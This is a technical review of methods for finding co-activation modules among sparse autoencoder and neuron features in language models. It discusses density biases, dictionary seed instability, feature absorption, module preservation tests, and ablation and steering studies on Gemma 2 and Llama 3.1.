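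Context-binding features are the hardest for module detection to place. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering the model towards one feature or the other, then asking a second language model which feature's activating passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A feature like this would co-activate with casino features in one document and healthcare features in another. It would have real links to many modules, but a partition would have to assign it to one.

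Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and most of their analysis covers one model. They suspect that some of the unexplained features are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### The connectome of Gemma 3

Researchers have also drawn larger conclusions from hubs. In a connectome study presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Deng and Jin ask whether very different optimisation processes produce similar internal organisation. Networks in the brain's cortex have short paths between nodes, distinct communities, a few very well-connected hubs, and activity patterns that don't simply follow the physical wiring. Deng and Jin report all four properties in transcoder features from Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, at values they describe as similar to the cortex's.

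The evidence goes beyond a loose resemblance. The four properties appear together in both models, and the hubs and communities have interpretable themes, from tokenization to syntax and meaning. The networks also look fractal at scales smaller than a community, and the coupling between layers goes through distinct phases with depth. It would be interesting if next-token prediction led to the same organisation as evolution did.

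The trouble is that several of these properties can arise without any relationship between features. The usual small-world score is

$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

The small-world score is $\sigma = (C/C_{\text{rand}})/(L/L_{\text{rand}})$, where $C$ measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, $L$ is the average path length, and the denominators are the values for random networks. A network with a score well above 1 counts as small-world. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 independent features, 100 with a density of 0.2 and the rest with a density of 0.002, and two features are linked if they coincide at least 100 times in a million tokens. Two dense features coincide about 40,000 times, a dense and a rare one about 400 times, and two rare ones about four times. Each rare feature is therefore linked only to the 100 dense features. Its neighbours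 are all linked to one another, and any two rare features are two steps apart. Compared with a random network that has the same number of links, $\sigma$ is about 85.

If the null model preserved each node's degree, the score would be exactly 1, because no other network has these degrees. Whether the network looks strongly small-world or unremarkable therefore depends on the null model.

A suitable test for Deng and Jin's networks would be to shuffle each feature's activations across tokens independently. This keeps each feature's density but removes all relationships between features.

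| Reported property | Would the shuffled data show it? |
|---|---|
| Small-world structure | Yes, if links depend on raw counts |
| Very well-connected hubs | Yes, if links depend on raw counts and densities vary widely |
| Communities | Possibly, since algorithms find modules in random networks |
| Activity that doesn't follow the wiring | Yes, because shuffling removes any match |
| Communities with interpretable themes | No |

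A measure that corrects for chance would remove most of the first two effects. Deng and Jin's abstract doesn't specify their co-activation measure or mention a null model, although a standard small-world score would include some comparison with random networks. The themes are their strongest evidence of real structure, but a mixture of subjects in the text can also produce themed communities, and neither themes nor communities are unique to the cortex. The agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they belong to the same family and have dictionaries of the same size.

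*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on applying brain-network methods to language models, argues that researchers must state what their nodes and links are, which text they used, which null model they compared against, and what behaviour the network should predict. Otherwise, it warns, claims about small-world structure or modularity mainly reflect preprocessing choices. It calls for null models that preserve the number of links, each node's degree and the order of the layers.

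Other language-model studies differ in how much weight they give to such measures. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of components associated with lower-level abilities had more connections in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and interprets this as a sign that higher-level abilities reuse them. However, connectivity alone can't show whether components are reused or just active often. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports modularity and path efficiency for networks of attention heads, but does not use them as primary evidence because they depend on how the graph is built.

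### Correcting for density

An analyst who wants modules that dense features haven't distorted has three main options, and each of them sacrifices something.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete dense features | Hubs that link to everything | Real components, and the ability to control for them |
| Score coincidences against expectation | Links due to density alone | Sensitivity to dense features' real partners |
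| Use partial correlation | Links between features that a dense feature drives | Links within redundant groups |

Deleting hub features is the simplest way to handle them. Deng and colleagues pruned features by density in Gemma, and Shilov and colleagues treat Llama neurons that are almost always influential as a separate case. But the cut-off is arbitrary and can separate features that belong together. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for next tokens beginning with "c" has a density of 0.14, while one for "cu" has a density of 0.006. A cut-off of 0.1 would remove the broad feature and keep the narrow one. Deletion also leaves a dense feature's influence in the data. If two features are both active at the start of paragraphs, they will still correlate after the analyst deletes the feature that tracks paragraph position, and the analyst can no longer use that feature to explain the correlation.

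Scoring against expectation, with PMI or a z-score, handles the original example well, since the unrelated pair scores zero. But it gives low scores to real relationships with dense features. Suppose a feature of density 0.001 is active only when a feature of density 0.5 is. They share 1,000 tokens in a million instead of the expected 500, which gives a PMI of 1 bit and a z-score of about 32. Two features of density 0.001 that share just 5% of their tokens get a stronger link, with a PMI of 5.6 bits and a z-score of 49, even though the first relationship is perfectly reliable. A correction of this kind also did not fully remove the bias in gene networks. When Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) kept only links stronger than the genes' degrees predicted, the most predictable groups still tended to contain genes with unusually many or unusually few functions.

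Partial correlation keeps the dense features and uses them as controls, so it would remove the link between the two paragraph features. The nodewise LASSO does this for many features at once. Antipodal pairs are a particular problem because one half largely determines the other. Controlling for one half leaves little variation in the other, so both halves may lose their stable links to other features. Merging the two halves into a single signed variable before building the network would avoid this.

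An analyst could also leave dense features out while forming the modules, then correlate each dense feature with every module's eigenfeature. A context-binding feature could then belong to several modules without causing them to merge. This procedure can't discover a module made up entirely of dense features, so the analyst would have to search for such modules separately.

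## How the choice of dictionary changes the network

Retraining the dictionary can change the list of features, whereas correcting for density changes only the links between them. Two dictionaries for the same layer may share fewer than half their features, so their networks can differ even if the model, the text and all the module search settings are the same.

### Splitting, duplication and absorption

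As a dictionary gets wider, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens and always coincide, so their phi is 1. A wider dictionary then splits the first into five, each active on a fifth of those tokens. Each part has a phi of 0.45 with the second feature, and a soft threshold of 6 reduces that to 0.008. There are also no positive links between the parts, because only one is active at a time. The split doesn't change PMI with the second feature, which is 6.6 bits for the original feature and for each part.

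Duplication happens when two dictionary entries respond to the same concept. If both are active whenever that concept appears, they form a very tight module that contains only one concept. If only one is active at a time, they look unrelated.

Absorption removes links that should be certain. A dictionary might have a broad "parent" feature for tokens that start with S and a narrow "child" feature for "snake". Every "snake" token starts with S, so the parent should be active whenever the child is. In practice, the parent often stays inactive on "snake", and the child's direction carries the information about the first letter instead.

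The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $n$ a perpendicular direction for whatever is distinctive about "snake", both of length 1. On "snake", the model's activation contains $s + n$, and the SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

Two features: $s + n = 1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot n$

One feature: $s + n = \sqrt{2} \cdot \dfrac{s + n}{\sqrt{2}}$

Both are exact, but the second uses one active feature instead of two, and its total strength is 1.41 instead of 2. The SAE can also easily keep the parent inactive on "snake" by giving it the encoder vector $s - n$, which gives 0 on "snake" and 1 on other words that start with S.

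Suppose that 5% of tokens start with S and that "snake" appears 100 times in a million tokens. Without absorption, the "starts with S" and "snake" features fire together 100 times, compared with five expected by chance, so their PMI is 4.3 bits. With absorption, they never fire together, and the network shows a weak negative association where there should be a link. If the "sun" and "salt" features also absorb the "starts with S" feature, the three words are left unconnected, because that feature was their only shared neighbour.

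Dictionary training reduces its loss by the same amount each time it eliminates a co-activation, so the largest reductions come from the pairs of features that activate together most reliably. Module detection depends on these pairs.

Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem, reproduced it in toy models with known features. In one, an SAE had exactly as many entries as there were features, and one feature (the child) was active only when another (the parent) was. The SAE learned a parent entry that was inactive whenever the child was present, and a child entry whose direction was the sum of the two features' directions. Spare capacity didn't help, since an SAE with eight entries for four independent features left two unused, duplicated one feature, and used another entry for two features occurring together. Each feature was active 20% of the time, so the separate entries for those two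 would have a phi of −0.19, even though the features were independent.

Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions solved the problem in these toy models, but only when the dictionary had enough entries. In a toy model with 20 features and five dictionary entries, making one feature accompany two others mixed it into both of their entries. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so an analyst can't tell whether a dictionary is large enough. SAEs with this constraint trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed similar faults.

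Some researchers treat co-activation as a defect to train away. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised features whose directions a much smaller dictionary could easily rebuild. He chose the penalty's settings largely by how far they lowered the average size of phi. For GPT-2 Large, the average fell by 7.5%, and automated descriptions of the features became about 8% more accurate. One feature for "too" split into one for "too hot" and another for "me too". The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because four other ordinary SAEs averaged only about 2% more co-activation than the new one. Still, if the approach succeeds, it will improve the features but weaken the signal used to find modules.

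Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. Their method infers which features are parents of which, then moves absorbed content from the child back to its parents during training. They report that this substantially reduces absorption. But the inferred graph shapes the dictionary, so a network built from that dictionary is not independent evidence of how the model organises its features.

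### A test of concept hierarchies

The training method has a clear effect in real data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on representations of images. For five, they built a hierarchy by linking a parent to a child if the parent was usually active when the child was. The sixth has a hierarchy built in. The table gives averages over three seeds for the image model CLIP, except for matching pursuit, which produced an empty graph.

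| Training method | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, keeps the *K* largest strengths | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Assigns features to groups | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Nested limits on active features | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not. This discourages similar features from being active together, so almost no pair met the criterion. Every row used the same images and the same CLIP model, so the differences come from the dictionaries.

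The standard SAE's hierarchy made sense by other measures. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and children of the same parent resembled one another. But parents were seldom active at the same time as any of their children. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which both features are active but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. This weakening would not show up in a network based only on whether each feature is active, but it would produce a weaker link in one based on Pearson correlation. Building the hierarchy into training guaranteed that parents and children were active together, but the resulting hierarchy had little meaning.

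The hierarchies barely changed in size between seeds. For the standard SAE, the number of features varied by about 2%. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the structures are not sensitive to the training process, but two hierarchies could each have 2,120 features and share none. Showing that the structure is stable would require comparing which features are linked in each hierarchy. The study used images, so the numbers may differ for text.

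### Co-occurring clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied how dictionary width affects clusters of features in language models. They used seven SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 features, and SAEs on four layers of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, they counted a feature as active if its strength exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise. They scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity on single tokens, then removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Each remaining group of two or more was a cluster.

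Wider dictionaries had less co-occurrence per pair and smaller clusters. The drop in co-occurrence is largely arithmetic, because a wider dictionary has many more possible pairs. A dictionary of 768 features has about 295,000, and one of 49,152 has 1.2 billion. About 30 features were active per token in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries, which makes 435 active pairs. If 30 were active in both dictionaries, the average pair would coincide about 4,100 times less often in the wider one. The researchers' comparison with independent features is more informative. Pairs that coincided more often than they would if the features were independent became less common as width increased.

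The trend in cluster size is harder to interpret because the search used a separate cut-off for each dictionary. Clarke and colleagues think that narrower features can activate more independently, so co-occurrence will matter less in large dictionaries. Absorption could produce the same trend by hiding relationships that still exist. Their results include a possible case in Gemma, where a cluster for number words contained "two" to "ten" but not "one". A feature for "one" aligned more closely with the model's direction for number words than the features in the cluster did, but it rarely co-occurred with them.

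The clusters were mainly of two kinds. In one kind, composition, each feature contributes part of the meaning. One cluster in GPT-2 has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second "Tuesday" feature when examined alone. The eighth is active alongside a day's feature when the token has no space before it, so together they distinguish "Monday" from " Monday". In a Gemma cluster, the features for "some of" and "all of" are both active on intermediate phrases. The "some of" feature is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" feature is stronger on "almost all of".

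When a word is ambiguous, the features represent its competing readings. A GPT-2 cluster for "how" separates questions ("How did you guys meet?") from statements of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). On "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activity spreads over several features. The researchers suggest that this spread represents the model's uncertainty.

The two kinds of cluster should respond differently to interventions. Removing the eighth feature from the weekday cluster should erase the information about spaces but leave the day intact, whereas removing one reading of "how" should push the model towards the other. Both kinds would look much the same as co-activation modules, although a composition cluster often has one hub linked to all the other members. An analyst who deleted hubs in advance would lose the eighth feature, which makes the weekday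 cluster interesting.

These examples show that co-activation can reveal roles that aren't apparent from single features. They don't show how often it does, because the researchers searched for interpretable clusters by hand. The researchers also did not test the clusters by ablation.

### Changing only the random seed

The features an SAE learns also depend heavily on the random numbers used to initialise it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

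If each feature had a 42% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, both ends of a link would reappear in 18% of cases, and all the features in a ten-feature module would reappear about once in 6,000. On average, about four of the ten would reappear. The real losses are probably less evenly spread, because related features may reappear or disappear together.

Wider dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one SAE were absent from the other eight. Many of those features were easy to interpret, so interpretability does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

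Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained any feature with a similar decoder direction. This test is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the average feature passed it about 75% of the time. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

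| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest strengths | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The most stable dictionary is also the least accurate. More training improves stability only up to a point, as about 8% of features in the main design were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

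Losing the unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. They are active less than half as often as stable ones and more often respond to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the difference in activity, but removing the unstable ones still affected the model's predictions much less. An analyst with several dictionaries could therefore build the network from stable features alone and lose relatively little.

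### Are groups more stable than features?

Instability might also arise because different directions can describe the same thing. If a model represents something in a plane, any two directions that span the plane describe it equally well, and each training run may produce a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

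They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2, where the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features closely approximated the corresponding subspace in other runs. This is encouraging, but by their measure the subspace occupies about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so its recurrence is weak evidence that a particular group of ten features will recur.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives more specific evidence, although it concerns attribution and not co-activation. It compares graphs that estimate how features in one layer affect features in the next. Matching features one to one across seeds reproduced 22% of a graph's squared strength. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed raised this to 57%, and a single feature was enough for only 20% of the decoder directions. Much of a network's structure can therefore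 survive a change of seed even without a one-to-one match between its nodes.

In the same study, Li found a weakness in co-activation counts. For connections between active features, combinations of the other seed's features reproduced 85% of the graph when they could include any of those features, but 47% when they could include only the active ones. Most of the loss came from features that had just missed the cut-off for being active. Two dictionaries can therefore contain similar information but differ in which features are active. Recording how close each feature came to the cut-off might give more reproducible networks than recording only whether it was active.

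Matching features by how similar their directions are is also imperfect. In the toy experiments of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a well-trained SAE appeared to recover 22 features, but for two of them the matching dictionary entry was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of 22 features, including some whose directions matched almost perfectly. A matching procedure should also check that the two features are active on the same tokens.

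### Random controls

A reproducible dictionary can still reflect the text more than the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automated descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap between random and trained models was wider at smaller sizes. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, didn't become more abstract in later layers.

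This is a serious concern for modules because even a random model gives each word a consistent representation. An SAE can therefore learn features for particular words, and words from the same subject will group together regardless of what the model has learned. This is another reason to repeat a module analysis on an untrained model.

Checking whether features are stable across seeds offers some protection against features that don't reflect what the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features' descriptions could still score well.

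In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their most successful version started with random decoder directions and required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for a normal SAE. With fixed random directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. For another SAE design, fixing the directions reduced the share of variance explained from 85% to 58%.

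The near-tie is less damaging than it first appears, because the constraint leaves considerable room for learning. A direction at the limit can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is its random starting point and $u$ is learned, so 36% of its squared length can be learned. Matching can therefore underestimate agreement. If two such SAEs learned the same $u$ from unrelated starting points, their directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36, well below the usual cut-off of 0.7.

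Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves. Trained dictionaries do better than random ones on other tests. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment on a well-studied circuit that GPT-2 uses to work out who received something in a sentence. In that experiment, an SAE with a fixed random decoder gave markedly worse control than trained SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained dictionary also clearly outperformed a random one of the same width at matching biomedical concepts.

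In a further experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This suggests that modules of rare features, such as one for an unusual kind of request, are the most likely to be missed, because the dictionary might never have learned their members.

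### Testing whether a module is preserved

Module preservation statistics, which Peter Langfelder and colleagues introduced in 2011, are a standard way for geneticists to check whether a module found in one dataset exists in another. The analyst takes a module from a reference network and looks up the same genes in a test network, without clustering the test network. Otherwise, a module could seem lost only because the clustering algorithm divided it differently.

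The statistics ask two questions. Density measures whether the members still have strong links to one another. Connectivity measures whether the pattern of links is the same, for example whether the module's hubs are still its hubs. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, a new network in which C had become the best-connected member could have the same density but a different pattern. For each statistic, the analyst compares the module with random groups of the same size:

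$$Z = \frac{\text{module's value} - \text{average for random groups}}{\text{standard deviation for random groups}}$$

A summary score averages the two kinds:

$$Z_{\text{summary}} = \frac{Z_{\text{density}} + Z_{\text{connectivity}}}{2}$$

By convention, a score below 2 counts as no evidence of preservation, a score from 2 to 10 as weak to moderate evidence, and a score above 10 as strong evidence. Large modules tend to score higher, so researchers can rank modules with a companion statistic that depends less on size.

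This is easiest to apply to a language model when only the text changes. Both networks then have the same dictionary and therefore the same features, so the analyst can test a module found in web text directly on legal documents or code. As in ablation tests, the random groups should match the module's densities as well as its size.

If the dictionary is retrained with a new seed, the analyst first has to match its features to the original ones, and many will have no match. Scoring only the matched members would favour the module, because those are its stable part, so the analyst should also report how many members were lost and draw the random groups from matched features too. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed, so researchers can't run this test on Gemma Scope alone. The shared seed could also make its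 dictionaries look more alike than independently trained ones.

When two dictionaries differ in width, matching their features one to one makes little sense, because one feature in the first may correspond to five in the second. A researcher could instead run both dictionaries on the same tokens, calculate each module's eigenfeature, and check whether the eigenfeature of a module in one dictionary rises and falls with that of a module in the other. This would test whether the modules agree even if none of their features match. Gene studies usually lack this option because they typically compare the same genes in different samples.

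None of the studies of clusters, seeds or hierarchies described above uses module preservation statistics, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied them to dictionary features. The existing evidence covers single features, broad subspaces, attribution graphs and overall counts, so it doesn't establish how many co-activation modules would reappear with a different seed.

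## Testing modules by intervention

A module could reappear with every seed and still play no part in the model's computation, so the direct test is to switch it off. Two studies from 2026 did this for many groups at once, and their results seem to conflict. Deng and colleagues grouped SAE features by co-activation and used the groups to redirect a model's answers about countries almost every time. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons, and the groups they built from activation alone explained no more predictions than shuffled groups.

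### Steering Gemma 2 with groups of features

In a study at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, Deng and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B three sets of questions. Each question combines a concept with a relation. In "the capital city of China", the concept is China and the relation is "capital city".

| Task | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 10 countries | Capital, currency, main language |
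| Word translation | 11 English words | Spanish, French, German |
| Verb transformation | 8 verbs | Synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form, first letter |

The unmodified model answered every question correctly. To find groups, the researchers wrote one prompt for each pair of concept and relation. The prompt for China's capital first gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as examples. They ran it through the model with an SAE of 16,384 features at each layer, then built a network in four steps:

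1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest at any token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Delete features with a density above 0.01, and any features left without links.
4. Treat each connected group that remains as a component.

This method is much simpler than WGCNA or Leiden. It also has the single-token problem described earlier, because "China" appears only once in its prompt. The China component may therefore be little more than a list of the sparse features that respond to "China". It would be useful to know whether such a list works just as well when compiled without a network.

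Most components had little effect when ablated, but two or three per prompt had a large effect. The changes were often easy to interpret. The intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answers were capitals of other countries: Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). Without the capital component, "Beijing" fell to 6.4%, behind "the" and "China". When the model had to translate "love" into Spanish, removing the Spanish component made "Love" its top answer.

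In the main steering experiment, the researchers ablated the component for, say, China and raised the features in the Nigeria component by a fixed fraction of their highest recorded strength. They counted the steering as successful if the model then gave the right answer for Nigeria. The test questions used new wording and no examples, so a component had to work outside the prompt it came from.

| What they replaced | Country facts | Country facts, best single feature | Translation | Verbs |
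|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 83% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 64% | 19% |

The country results cover 270 trials for concepts, 60 for relations and 540 for both together. The figures for Gemma 2 9B on the same task were similar, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

The concept results are less surprising than they look, because eight of the ten country components and all the word and verb components begin in the model's first layer. Replacing the features for "China" with those for "Nigeria" that early is close to editing the question, and a model that can answer questions about Nigeria should then do so. Relation components are mostly in the last quarter to half of the network, after much of the processing, so steering with them is better evidence that a group of features has a role in the computation.

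With verbs, the intervention switched the model to giving a first letter 81% of the time, but never to giving a synonym, an antonym or a past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that a component can promote a particular country's name or words in a particular language, but no fixed set of words counts as "antonyms", so attention heads may handle such relations instead. This fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that features supporting an operation rarely push the output in one consistent direction. Amplifying such features may therefore not be a fair test of them.

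Some components were also incomplete. When the researchers replaced "fish" with another word, the model often gave an answer related to water. For example, steering from "fish" to "run" in Spanish produced the word for "river". Some knowledge connected with fish was evidently outside the fish component.

### How much credit co-activation deserves

Deng and colleagues used their own judgement to choose among the candidate components from the network. For country facts, they ablated components and selected those that changed the answer in the most interpretable way. No single component was good enough for translation or verbs, so they merged several that seemed relevant. For countries and translation, they then kept only the part of each component that recurred across contexts. For verbs, they used a separate version for each concept-relation pair because this steered the model better. They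 think a simple algorithm could replace these judgements by ranking components by effect and keeping what the top ones share, but they have not tested one.

They also chose the steering strength that gave the highest success rate on the same questions they report. For concepts, the choice mattered a great deal:

| Strength, as a fraction of the maximum | Countries | Words to translate | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
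| 0.05 | 87% | 75% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 3% | 6% |

Relation steering was more forgiving. For country facts, it succeeded at least 60% of the time at every strength from 0.10 to 1.

Whole components did 10 to 15 percentage points better than single features, which supports using groups. However, the researchers compared them only on country facts, and they do not report tuning the strength separately for single features, which might need more amplification. A group also changes more of the model's activity than one feature. The gap shows that several well-chosen features work better than one, but not that co-activation is the best way to choose them.

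A specificity test is more reassuring. The researchers ablated each task's components and measured accuracy on all three tasks. For the task whose components they had ablated, they left out questions that shared a concept or relation with those components.

| Components removed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
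| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the country components doesn't break the model in general. Removing the verb components hurts performance on translation almost as much as on other verb questions, so calling them verb modules would be misleading.

Deng and colleagues do not report testing a random group of features of the same size. The weak effects of most other components are a partial substitute, but those components may have contained fewer features or less active ones. A proper control would match a component's size, activity and layers. This control matters most for ablation, because a random group could easily disrupt the model's answer about China but is unlikely to make it name Nigeria's currency.

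Such controls are practical. Hoang and colleagues used matched random sets in the ablations described earlier, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied a similar control to steering. It compared a cluster of three features with five unrelated trios, matched so that each trio altered the activations by the same amount. The cluster produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples, and the unrelated trios in none of 360. Four of the seven came from a single prompt about a recipe, so the effect may be narrow. The share of samples that degenerated ranged from 8% to 54% across the unrelated trios, so a single random group would be an unreliable baseline.

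The method transferred badly to transcoders. Using transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues switched the target language in about 27% of attempts, compared with 98% using SAEs. They found components with any effect for only seven of the eleven words. They had to lower the correlation cut-off to 0.7, which produced large, overlapping components, and then kept only the features unique to each language. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the top features without changing the answer. They think some of the relevant information was in the transcoder's error, the part of the MLP's output that its features do not reproduce, which feature co-activation can't detect.

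### Neuron communities in Llama

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influence its next-token prediction together, without choosing a task first. They ran the model on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to cover code, foreign languages, quizzes and similar material.

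They scored each neuron at the last token of the prompt:

$$a_j = \left| h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely token. The derivative, or gradient, measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation were set to zero. This product is called an attribution score, and one backward pass gives it for every neuron.

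Attribution and activation can rank neurons in opposite orders. If attribution is activation times gradient, a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.01, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. By this measure, the second neuron matters 60 times as much to the prediction, though it is only a fifth as active.

As a check, the researchers looked for the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found to perform base-10 addition in layer 18. The 40 neurons with the highest attribution on addition prompts included 17 of them. Forty neurons chosen at random from that layer would include fewer than one on average.

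For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together on at least five prompts and far more often than their separate frequencies predicted. If two neurons each appear on a fraction $p_i$ and $p_j$ of $N$ prompts, and together on $n_{ij}$, the usual approximation for such a z-score is

$$z_{ij} \approx \frac{n_{ij} - N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i p_j}}$$

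Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together on about ten. They would need to share 36 prompts to reach the minimum z-score of 8, and about 820 to form a group of two at a resolution of 256.

The researchers divided the network with Leiden at six resolutions and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community explained a prompt if it passed three tests in the same set of layers:

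| Test | What they removed | Required divergence from the normal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

If a model is almost certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability falls to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it falls to about 82%.

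At least one community passed on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A single community passed across at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and across at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough on 6.7%. A prompt is "explained" here only in the sense that a small group of neurons accounted for what the MLP neurons contributed in one or more layers.

A prompt also had many chances to pass, because the researchers tried every consecutive run of a community's layers, and a community spread over ten layers has 55 such runs. Some groups will pass by luck, so the 10.3% should be compared with the roughly 3% that shuffled communities reached.

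Most of the communities do fairly simple jobs. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of them. Of these, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other" and 20% mainly suppressed particular words. Only 4% dealt with retrieval or computation. Grammar made up 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts they explained. The researchers warn that the labels may be inaccurate, and that the mixture may not reflect the whole model because the method finds frequent behaviours more easily.

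### Six neurons that follow "an"

The clearest example is the six neurons mentioned earlier, one in each of six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The full community they came from passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

That figure doesn't show how often the neurons matter when "an" appears, so the researchers also sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them.

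| What they removed in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All neurons except the four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

In the third row, only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers were enough to roughly preserve the prediction. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gave "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top answer was "crucial", which doesn't fit after "an". Ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little. The exceptions to the main result include stock expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can predict the noun without these neurons.

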